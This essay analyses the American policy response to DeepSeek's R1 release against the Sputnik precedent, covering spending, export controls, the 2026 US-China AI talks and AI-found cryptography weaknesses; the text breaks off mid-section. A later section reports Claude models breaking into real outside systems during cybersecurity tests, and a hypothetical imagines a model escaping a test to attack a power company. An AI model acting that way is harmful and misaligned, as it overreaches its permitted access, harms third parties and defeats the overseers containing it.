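On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had shown the first well-known model of this kind, o1, in September 2024.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek's engineers trained the model. They started from V3 and had it write 16 answers to each of a large set of problems in mathematics, coding and logic. A program checked the answers against the known solution or ran the code on test cases. The training then made the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the average of the 16. The engineers gave this first version, R1-Zero, no human examples of good reasoning, but its score on the AIME, a mathematics contest for American high school students, rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent. Its reasoning was hard to read and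 sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so for R1 they added several thousand readable examples and further rounds of training.

| Test | Subject | OpenAI o1 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | Competition mathematics | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces (rating) | Programming contests | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (%) | Repairing real software | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider (%) | Editing code in several languages | 61.7 | 53.3 |
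| GPQA Diamond (%) | Graduate-level science | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA (%) | Short factual questions | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 equaled o1 in mathematics and contest programming, was somewhat behind in science and did much worse on factual questions. DeepSeek's staff took the o1 scores from OpenAI's reports because they could not easily use o1 from mainland China. Outside evidence came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. On January 24, R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model, once the ranking was adjusted for style.

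R1 did not put China ahead, because OpenAI had already announced a stronger model, o3, in December 2024. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that o3 solved 25 percent of the problems in a very hard mathematics test on which o1 had managed 2 percent. R1 stood out because anyone could download it and DeepSeek charged about 27 times less for its use than OpenAI did for o1. Users could also read R1's reasoning, while OpenAI kept its models' reasoning hidden. Amodei suspected that this visible reasoning was one of the main reasons R1 attracted so much attention.

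### From the release to the market fall

R1 came out on the day of President Trump's second inauguration. On January 21 Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and other companies to invest up to $500 billion of private money in data centers. Over the following days DeepSeek's free chatbot rose to the top of the app store rankings.

On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. StratNews Global's *Nvidia Sees Historic $593 Billion Drop Amid DeepSeek Disruption* put the loss at $593 billion, more than twice the previous record for a single company in one day. American stocks together lost over $1 trillion.

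Investors had learned nothing new about the technology that Monday, since V3 and its cost figure had been public for a month and R1 for a week. The size of the fall is also a poor measure of how much Americans feared China. In *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary for the London defense institute RUSI, Huw Roberts writes that investors worried that AI companies would need fewer chips than the market had assumed, and that American companies would face stronger Chinese competition. An equally cheap model from an American laboratory would also have raised the first worry.

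Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's share price "baffling," since cheaper training had always led companies to train better models instead of buying fewer chips. The stock's later rise supports his view, as Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion in July 2025.

### Was it a Sputnik moment?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known use of the label, reported on the morning of the market fall (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*). That day Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said in a floor speech that people were already using the phrase (Schumer, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). The next day he made the comparison himself, recalling the satellite and saying that the country now faced "a similar inflection point" (Senate Democrats, *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan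 Efforts*).

The columnist Fareed Zakaria wrote in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment* that the release was in some ways a bigger event than Sputnik, because few people in 1957 thought the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than the American one. In April, R Street Institute analyst Adam Thierer (2025) opened his written testimony to the House Science Committee under the heading "China Has Caught Up."

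At the same hearing, Tim Fist (2025) of the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, called the Sputnik analogy "rhetorically powerful, but technically misleading." He said Sputnik was a dramatic leap in capability, while DeepSeek's best work was comparable to American models from about eight months earlier. He added that the Soviet Union used its own technology and kept it secret, whereas DeepSeek relied on American chips and methods invented by American researchers, and gave its models away.

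Yasir Atalan also stressed the American hardware in CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*. He added that AI companies continuously improve on each other's work, so no single release can settle the contest as Sputnik settled the race to orbit. He concluded that DeepSeek was not a Sputnik moment "yet." Roberts saw few meaningful parallels. DeepSeek had bought its H800s before the United States banned their sale to China in October 2023, so the export controls had not had time to take full effect. He thought a true Sputnik moment could come if Chinese researchers made rapid progress with a different kind of AI, such as systems modeled on the brain. Or China might put cheap AI to better use across its economy, and Americans would realize only slowly that they had fallen behind.

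The critics are right about DeepSeek but make Sputnik sound more impressive than it was, since the US Army could have orbited a satellite first. Sputnik and R1 both came from a rival that was closer than most Americans had believed, and both alarmed people more than the technical gap justified. The important difference is that Sputnik's launch raised fears of nuclear missiles, while R1 had no comparable military use in January 2025.

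DeepSeek's release fits the definition of a threat shock, though a mild one. Fist told the committee that its impact "caught Washington off guard" even though the company's research was public and its reliance on American chips was known. Zoe Lofgren (2025), the committee's senior Democrat, said the two models had made many Americans realize they could not take their lead for granted.

### Could anyone have predicted the low cost?

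Amodei and Fist argued that V3 was roughly what the industry should have expected, because the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold each year. Their numbers support this conclusion less firmly than they suggested.

Fist estimated that V3 had cost a tenth as much as equivalent American models from eight months earlier. On the trend of a fourfold fall each year, costs would have dropped by a factor of about 2.5 in that time. By his figures, V3 was four times cheaper than the trend, or about a year ahead of it, so his judgment that it "wasn't too far off" is generous.

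Amodei reached a different result because he did not accept that V3 was equivalent. He assumed that V3's lower quality relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would by itself halve the training cost. He also expected costs to have fallen three- or fourfold since Sonnet was trained, so V3 could cost up to eight times less to train and still be on trend. He thought the real gap was no larger than that. Whether DeepSeek beat the trend therefore depends on how good V3 was, which varied by task. In Anthropic's experience, Sonnet was much better at practical coding.

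A model this cheap was due within a year or so anyway, but as Amodei acknowledged, no one could have predicted from the trend in costs that a Chinese company would be the first to build one.

### How Chinese state media described it

Chinese state media at first treated R1 as a triumph. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, compared official and public discussion in China and the United States. They found that in February 2025 the state news agency Xinhua described R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in the lead. Another Xinhua article claimed that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that export controls could hold back Chinese AI. Engineers on the Chinese website Zhihu were more cautious and noted that the company still depended on Nvidia's software.

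By July 2026 the official line had changed, and People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) rejected the comparison as a product of Cold War thinking. In its account, Sputnik came out of a military contest in which each side kept its technology to itself, while DeepSeek had made AI cheaper and more widely available for everyone. DeepSeek did publish its models, which supports that argument. But in the earlier articles, the state press had readily written about winning and losing when China seemed to be ahead.

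### Which responses did DeepSeek cause?

Several analysts expected the release to bring more federal money. Ed Mills, of the investment bank Raymond James, thought it would most likely increase federal investment in AI research and infrastructure (Meyer, 2025, *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*). The table lists what followed, along with Stargate, which people often mistake for a response.

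| Date | Measure | Federal money | Did DeepSeek cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 21, 2025 | Stargate | None, privately funded | No, Trump announced it before the panic |
| From January 2025 | Bans on official devices | Almost none | Yes |
| April to December 2025 | Decisions on chip exports | None | In part, for the restrictions |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | No budget of its own | No, but it may have influenced the contents |
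| November 2025 to July 2026 | Genesis Mission | Over $5 billion in commitments, much of it existing money | Probably very little |

The device bans are the clearest case. The Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek, on "security and ethical" grounds, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). Other agencies and several states followed. The main worry was that the app sent Americans' data to China. At the April hearing, Representative Jay Obernolte warned that the danger would grow once people let AI systems manage their finances and analyze their health records, TechTarget reported.

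On April 16 the House committee on competition with China called DeepSeek a "profound threat" to national security. SiliconANGLE's *China's DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025) reports that the committee also accused the company of training its models on data taken unlawfully from American AI companies. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had made a similar charge in January. The committee recommended tighter export restrictions but did not propose a large spending program.

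The United States both tightened and loosened its controls on chip exports. In his January essay Amodei had urged the government to ban sales to China of the H20, a less powerful Nvidia chip that DeepSeek reportedly also owned. In April 2025 the government began requiring licenses for those sales, and DeepSeek's success had strengthened the case for doing so. But in May the administration scrapped a broader rule from President Biden's last days that would have limited chip sales to most of the world. In July it agreed to let H20 sales resume, and in December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200. Fear of DeepSeek was probably not driving policy, since the government offered Chinese companies better chips within a year. None of these decisions cost the Treasury anything, and the later ones were meant to bring in money, because Trump wanted the government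 to get a share of the sales.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 contained more than 90 recommendations, on subjects from building permits for data centers to exports of American AI, but as a White House plan it could not appropriate money. Trump had ordered it on January 23, four days before the market fall, so the panic cannot have caused it. DeepSeek probably affected its contents, though. The plan encouraged American companies to publish open models and told a government testing center to study Chinese ones, and both ideas had become more popular since January.

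### Where the Genesis money came from

The largest sum is for the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge because it runs 17 national laboratories and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. On July 22, 2026, the administration announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments from over 15 agencies. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) quotes the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, saying that America's greatest scientific achievements came from "national mobilizations." The announcement does not separate new money from old or mention DeepSeek.

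Much of the known money for Genesis was already in the budget. The Institute for Progress, Fist's employer, traced the program's first two rounds of funding, $320 million for a shared computing platform and $294 million for research teams, and found that most of it came from DOE's regular appropriations or from funds the laboratories already controlled. The exception was the tax and budget law that Congress passed in July 2025, four months before Genesis began, which gave DOE $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for its nuclear weapons agency. The institute also found that the program's 26 scientific goals came largely from projects already under way at the laboratories.

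In April 2026, Carl Coe, DOE's chief of staff, said "we need a lot more" funding for the Genesis Mission but could not say how much, according to FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* (2026). The president's request for FY2027 included $1.2 billion for a new DOE office for AI and quantum computing, but it cut DOE's Office of Science, which pays for most of the laboratories' basic research, from $8.25 billion to $7.14 billion. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) shows that biological and environmental research would have lost 54 percent of its budget, and basic energy research 20 percent. For all of DOE's science offices together, the request was only $116 million higher than the year before.

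The House did not agree even to that exchange. Its spending bill included no money for the new office and raised funding for the Office of Science to $8.53 billion.

| Way of counting the federal money | Amount | Share of GDP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All federal commitments to Genesis | $5 billion | 0.016 |
| Request for the new AI and quantum office | $1.2 billion | 0.004 |
| AI research money in the 2025 budget law | $265 million | 0.0009 |
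| Net rise requested for DOE's science offices | $116 million | 0.0004 |

These shares assume a GDP of about $31 trillion. The best estimate of the money Congress had actually added by mid-2026 is the $265 million, perhaps plus some of the ordinary $80 million growth in DOE's computing research between FY2025 and FY2026. Other agencies may have put new money into the $5 billion, so the true figure could be higher. The Department of Energy (2026) announced on the same day more than $800 million in separate support from companies and other partners, which includes computing time and access to AI models as well as cash.

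Genesis is a science program, so the fairest comparison is with the civilian response to Sputnik, which cost at most about 0.17 percent of GDP a year. Even if all $5 billion for Genesis were new money and the government spent it in a single year, it would be a tenth of that share of GDP. The president's April 2026 military request was much larger, but it came 15 months after DeepSeek's release and covered the armed forces as a whole, so it is not good evidence of a delayed reaction to DeepSeek.

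The case that DeepSeek inspired Genesis is also weak. The Biden administration had planned a similar DOE program, called FASST, before anyone in Washington was worried about DeepSeek, but never got money for it. Competition with China was certainly one of the reasons for Genesis, but it had been one of the reasons for FASST too.

### Cuts elsewhere and a plan nobody funded

While promoting AI, the administration tried to shrink federal science as a whole. *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*, a July 2025 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, points out that Trump had proposed cutting the National Institutes of Health by nearly 40 percent and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which had grown rapidly after Sputnik, by 56 percent. The NSF cut alone would have been about $5 billion a year, as much as all the commitments to Genesis. Congress rejected most of these cuts for FY2026.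 The Office of Science received $8.25 billion that year, an increase of $10 million, which was less than inflation.

The administration had reasons other than DeepSeek for proposing the cuts, including its quarrel with the universities and its wish to reduce domestic spending. The blog post treats them as America's response to DeepSeek and a retreat from earlier ambition. But the cuts are evidence that DeepSeek did not frighten the White House enough to change its plans.

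Congress also had a plan ready. In May 2024 Schumer and three other senators had proposed raising federal spending on AI to $32 billion a year, according to Roll Call's *Schumer proposes 32 billion annual spending under AI road map* (2024). They asked for emergency appropriations to cover part of the increase. KUOW's *Bipartisan group of senators unveil plan to tackle artificial intelligence* notes that a national commission had recommended the same amount in 2021. In November 2024 another commission, which advises Congress on China, had called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI as capable as people.

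On January 27 Schumer reminded the Senate of his work on AI and asked for more, but he now led the minority, and Congress did not appropriate the money. The road map was modest even at its full $32 billion a year. Four years of that spending would have cost about 0.4 percent of one year's GDP in total, a fifth of the military increase after Sputnik.

### Private companies spent far more

Private investment in AI kept growing during and after the panic. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $240 billion on data centers, equipment and other capital projects in 2024, and more than $400 billion in 2025. Early in 2026 they planned to spend around $650 billion that year. AI accounted for most of the growth, though some of the spending was for other purposes.

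The rise from 2024 to 2025 alone was about 0.5 percent of GDP. That equals the yearly increase in military spending that people expected after Sputnik and is over 30 times the total commitments to Genesis.

DeepSeek caused little of this growth. Microsoft had announced its plans for 2025 at the beginning of January, and Meta had raised its own three days before the market fell. Alphabet and Amazon announced large increases in the first week of February, when fear might have led them to cut back. The release could have led companies to spend less, because it raised doubts about whether they needed so many chips, or more, because it gave them a strong competitor to beat. Their spending fits Amodei's prediction that companies would use any savings to train more capable models.

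This private money is probably the main reason the federal response was so much smaller than the one in 1957. Back then, no company would have built satellites or missiles for its own customers, so only the government could respond to the Soviet Union. In 2025 the companies that felt threatened could pay for their own response, as American chipmakers had partly done in the 1980s. The government could also add little to what they were doing. The Institute for Progress advised DOE to consider whether it should try to lead in computing at all, since industry was spending so much more.

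This explanation is incomplete, because companies do not pay for everything a worried government might want. Fist argued that companies had put much less effort into making models reliable and secure than into making them capable. He asked Congress for secure data centers, protection for power grids and other critical systems, and research into how AI models work internally. These would have been sensible things to buy in 2025, but Congress did not create a large program for any of them.

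### Which conditions for a large response were missing?

At least three of the four conditions that held in every earlier American surge were missing in 2025.

China had not attacked anyone with AI, and few officials thought R1 made an attack more likely within three years. Even the House committee that warned of a "profound threat" was mainly concerned about data, censorship and theft.

Officials also did not believe that American capabilities would fail against DeepSeek's. Thierer thought China had caught up, but most analysts put the United States some months ahead, with more and better chips. DeepSeek's founder had said that his company's problem was the American embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Officials who accepted this had a reason to tighten the embargo, which cost nothing, before they considered doubling any budget.

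President Trump was not alarmed. On January 27 he described DeepSeek's rise as "a wake-up call for our industries," which left the response to companies. He also said cheaper methods were "good because you don't have to spend as much money." Eisenhower had also doubted the danger from Sputnik in 1957, but he faced much stronger pressure from Congress.

It is harder to judge whether there was enough for the money to buy. Five percent of GDP was about $1.5 trillion a year, several times what the largest technology companies were spending on everything they built. Chip factories and power grids could not have met orders of that size within a year, and perhaps not within three. But nobody in government was trying to spend that much, so supply did not limit the response.

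DeepSeek is an easy test of these conditions, because almost any commercial surprise from a rival would fail to meet them. The case supports the view that a technical surprise alone does not produce a surge, but it cannot show how a government would react to an AI system that threatened its armed forces.

### Did later Chinese models have a larger effect?

A year after R1, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) called the episode "more of a hiccup" in *DeepSought*. The argument continued with each new Chinese release. Liu and Widder report that Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 again led people in Washington and Silicon Valley to ask who was winning.

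There is little sign that K3 led to more federal funding than R1 had. The $5 billion for Genesis came in the same month, but DOE had been planning since at least April to announce its research teams in July. The House had left the new AI office out of its bill in May, and K3 gave it no obvious reason to reconsider. The government's main new measures against Chinese AI companies that autumn were security warnings and tighter limits on their access to chips.

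Liu and Widder argue that talk of an AI race feeds on itself. Governments use it to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, which people then cite as proof that the race is real. American export controls fit this pattern well. After DeepSeek succeeded with chips that Nvidia had weakened for export, officials took that as a reason for stricter controls. The pattern is much weaker in federal spending, where nearly two years of such talk had produced only a few hundred million dollars in clearly new money.

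## Can an AI shock lead governments to slow down or defend themselves instead of racing?

DeepSeek's release alarmed Americans because a rival had done well. In the second half of 2026, much of the alarm came from American laboratories' own models, which had broken into outside computer systems and found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. The federal government responded by agreeing to talk with China, restricting Chinese access to American technology and urging the operators of its most sensitive networks to replace their cryptography sooner, but it did not slow AI development. By December 6 it had announced no large appropriation for any of these measures.

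### Why the source of a shock matters

When a rival pulls ahead, the danger is being behind, so a government can speed up its own work or hold the rival back, but slowing down at home would make things worse. When a domestic laboratory produces something dangerous, building a more capable model doesn't remove the danger and may add to it. The government also has powers at home that it lacks abroad. It can inspect the laboratory, require a license or order the work to stop, and it can repair whatever the new system might attack.

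The distinction soon becomes unclear, because a result in one country shows other countries what is possible. Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb after hearing that the Soviet Union could build one too. An American AI result can likewise become a reason to race once officials believe a Chinese laboratory is close behind.

Governments can more easily justify fixing security weaknesses than slowing AI development. Replacing weak cryptography makes a country safer whatever its rivals do, but a country that pauses AI research alone may lose its lead.

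Governments showed some restraint after at least one earlier shock. The Cuban missile crisis does not appear in Ramey's series, but in June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications line, and in August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Both kept testing underground and building weapons. The treaty was possible partly because each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance. No government has an equally reliable way to see what AI models a foreign laboratory is training.

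### The alarm of September 2026

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

By late September, prominent people in technology and politics had been calling for stricter AI rules for weeks, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Some in industry and government wanted to pause the most advanced work. *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead* (Oliphant, 2026) describes an unlikely alliance that month between Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. Both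 urged the government to slow the AI arms race.

On September 23 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Sanders argued that if the laboratories' leaders admitted they were losing control, it would be irresponsible to let them go further. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that either outperforms people at most mental tasks or is able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment (Stan, 2026, *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

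The bill would also immediately pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department and would have to submit plans before development and get its approval before releasing a model to the public.

The pause would not have covered DeepSeek's V3, the model behind the panic of January 2025, even if an American company had built it, because its training fell below the threshold. Researchers commonly estimate training at six operations per active parameter per token. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the limit. The bill would also ban systems that show certain warning signs, such as helping to design nuclear or biological weapons, but officials would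 have to test for those.

Foreign competition was the main practical objection. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The bill would direct the new department to seek such an agreement with the State Department's help. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, called for an agreement with Beijing on inspections and safety standards. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which had urged Trump and Xi to make an enforceable deal, did not endorse the ban, though it praised the sponsors.

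President Trump rejected the whole approach. At the United Nations on September 22, he attacked what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins." He also announced that he would call the technology superintelligence, or SI, because "artificial" made it sound fake. In later White House statements, "SI" means AI in general, while Sanders and Casar use "superintelligence" for systems that nobody has yet built.

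Four days later Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes." He put its lead over China at a year or more, and said some people thought it was two. A lead that long would let American laboratories stop for several months and still be ahead, but Trump treated it as something to protect rather than a chance to pause.

### What the United States and China agreed

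Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on September 20, and officials there discussed a way to communicate about AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and by September 26 the two governments had announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November.

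*China and US agree to establish AI safety channel*, an Associated Press report carried by KSL, describes the Chinese statement as one page long and light on details. The leaders also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. They did not commit to slowing AI development, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

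A communication channel between Washington and Beijing could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American model escaped a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack. Washington could use the channel to warn them promptly that the model had escaped, but this would help only if they believed it.

On November 10 Bessent said the U.S.-China talks would cover how to assess advanced models before companies deploy them and how to keep people in control, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the planned incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

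Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The phrase could mean anything from a shared test for dangerous models to a promise to keep talking, and by Trump's account the two men discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump also repeated his opposition to global rules, while Xi asked for coordination on safety. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over AI chips remained open. The firmest result of two months of diplomacy was therefore a plan for the two governments to warn each other about accidents.

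### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

Cryptography protects messages, payments and software updates with mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. RSA, one of the most widely used systems, depends on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors. Another common family uses elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could solve both kinds of problem. No such machine exists, but in 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published the first "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematical problems.

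Two AI discoveries became public within a week, and many people confused them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| November 30 | Anthropic announces a theoretical attack on post-quantum cryptography, found by unreleased models |
| December 2 | The National Security Agency (NSA) calls for a faster switch to post-quantum standards; eight technology companies support it |
| December 3 | British officials confirm an undisclosed discovery that affects cryptography in current use |
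| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI announce that each found weaknesses in some current cryptography |

The November attack was on two post-quantum algorithms, one of them ML-KEM. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the algorithms' mathematical foundations may be weaker than cryptographers had expected, but not by enough to stop using them. The NSA has announced no plan to drop ML-KEM.

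The other discovery is still secret. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some cryptography used on the internet. They had reported these weaknesses to the government and would not publish their methods. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the November papers and are not an immediate threat to the public.

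The companies did not name the algorithms, which left room for rumor. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Both accounts could be right if the discovery weakens RSA without breaking it, or if Prince was being cautious about what he could reveal.

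Bitcoin fell sharply and cybersecurity stocks rose. "Bank accounts are not being drained," an American official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay for *The world is not ending* (2026). The NSA and two other federal offices had already said on December 2 that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

This AI capability shock had no foreign culprit, and the first response was to repair vulnerable systems. The NSA told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up the switch to quantum-resistant encryption immediately. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the agency also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

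New cryptography protects future messages, but not copies that a foreign intelligence service has already stored. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later.

The government already had a plan, although officials had written it with quantum computers in mind. In June, the White House budget office told agencies to switch to quantum-proof encryption in phases and submit plans for doing so (Kelley, 2026, *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption*). NIST published a roadmap in October (Dille, 2026, *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards*). National security systems also faced a January 1 deadline under the NSA's existing rules (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The NSA could therefore respond by telling people to do sooner what they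 already had to do.

### A request to pause, and a small bill

The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). If the report is right, part of the government asked for restraint once a domestic result looked dangerous enough, even though the president had ruled out slowing AI as a whole.

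The companies announced no pause on December 5. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. But they defended the research, saying that finding a weakness early gives defenders time and that "American labs are not the only research labs." They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

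The companies' argument is strong for cryptography, where defenders can replace a weak algorithm if they learn of the weakness in time. It is weaker for discoveries with no quick fix, such as a recipe for a new disease. The companies also had an interest in making this argument, since a pause on one kind of research could lead to pauses on others.

The NSA's call came with no announced appropriation. In July 2024 the Biden White House estimated in its *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* that switching the government's most important civilian systems would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, or about 0.02 percent of one year's GDP. The estimate leaves out national security systems and everything that private companies must replace, and rushing would cost more. But even ten times as much federal money would be only about a tenth of the military response to Sputnik.

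The government also doesn't know how much money it needs. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026), an October report by Congress's auditors, examined the preparations of 24 large agencies and found that none had finished them. Many lacked cryptography experts or a process for listing the cryptography they use and estimating the cost of replacing it. Money would help with some of this, but an agency can't spend it well until it knows which of its systems need work.

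### Keeping technology from China

The United States was trying to slow China's laboratories down while preparing to talk with China about safety. On September 8, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

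The practice is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official calls it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. If the official is right, the leading American companies have helped train their competitors' models, and monitoring their customers better might do more to preserve the American lead than a new federal program.

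In November the U.S. government closed a gap in its chip controls. Chinese laboratories could not freely buy the best Nvidia chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries' data centers. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same day. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' concern that the new restrictions would test the improvement in relations.

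The rule may have a large effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access completely. A Chinese company has reason to exaggerate the harm while the two governments are negotiating, but DeepSeek's founder had also complained about chips.

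Measures like these cost the government little because it forbids sales instead of buying anything. The Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls had a budget of about $191 million in FY2024, roughly 0.02 percent of what the country spent on defense. Most of the cost falls on companies. When the government restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the company wrote off $4.5 billion in one quarter, more than 20 times the bureau's annual budget. Officials can also issue a rule without waiting for Congress.

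Denial is therefore an attractive first response, but it works only while the rival depends on something the United States controls. Eisenhower could not have stopped Sputnik by refusing to sell the Soviet Union rocket parts. China is investing heavily in its own chips, and each new restriction gives it another reason to do so. If those chips became good enough, the United States would lose this cheap option and have to choose between spending more and accepting a smaller lead.

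### Would voters support an AI build-up?

Any large program to build more powerful AI would need more data centers, and in November 2026 many Americans voted against having them nearby. According to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states, and the industry lost nearly all of them. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) lists Harwood, North Dakota, as the only exception. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

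These results probably overstate national hostility, because such measures reach the ballot mostly where opponents have already organized. They also covered a very small part of the country. The federal government could build on its own land, and the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centers in 2025. The complaint about electricity bills is harder to avoid, since a data center on federal land can still raise prices for everyone on the same grid. The government could address that complaint by paying for new power plants.

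Democrats also won both houses of Congress and will control them from January 2027. AI was a newly prominent campaign issue, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that AI decided few votes outside some local races, but that groups favoring safety rules did well and industry groups did badly. Strong AI legislation became much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

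Divided government does not rule out a surge in spending. Democrats controlled Congress in 1958 and gave Eisenhower more defense money than he had asked for. Democrats today could do the same for secure networks or safety research, which do not require a huge data center in anyone's town. Members who had campaigned on electricity bills and lost jobs would be harder to persuade to fund a faster race.

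Votes in calm times are a poor guide to what people will accept after an attack. The House that barely extended the draft in August 1941 voted for war four months later with almost no dissent. The 2026 results make a publicly backed AI build-up harder to start without an attack, but they are little help in predicting what would happen after one.

### Could the same fears lead to a government project?

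Some people who think AI is extremely dangerous would rather have the government build it than have less of it, and proposals for a national AI project draw on this view. One argument is that a system that could help someone make weapons or take control of vital networks should be kept out of private hands altogether.

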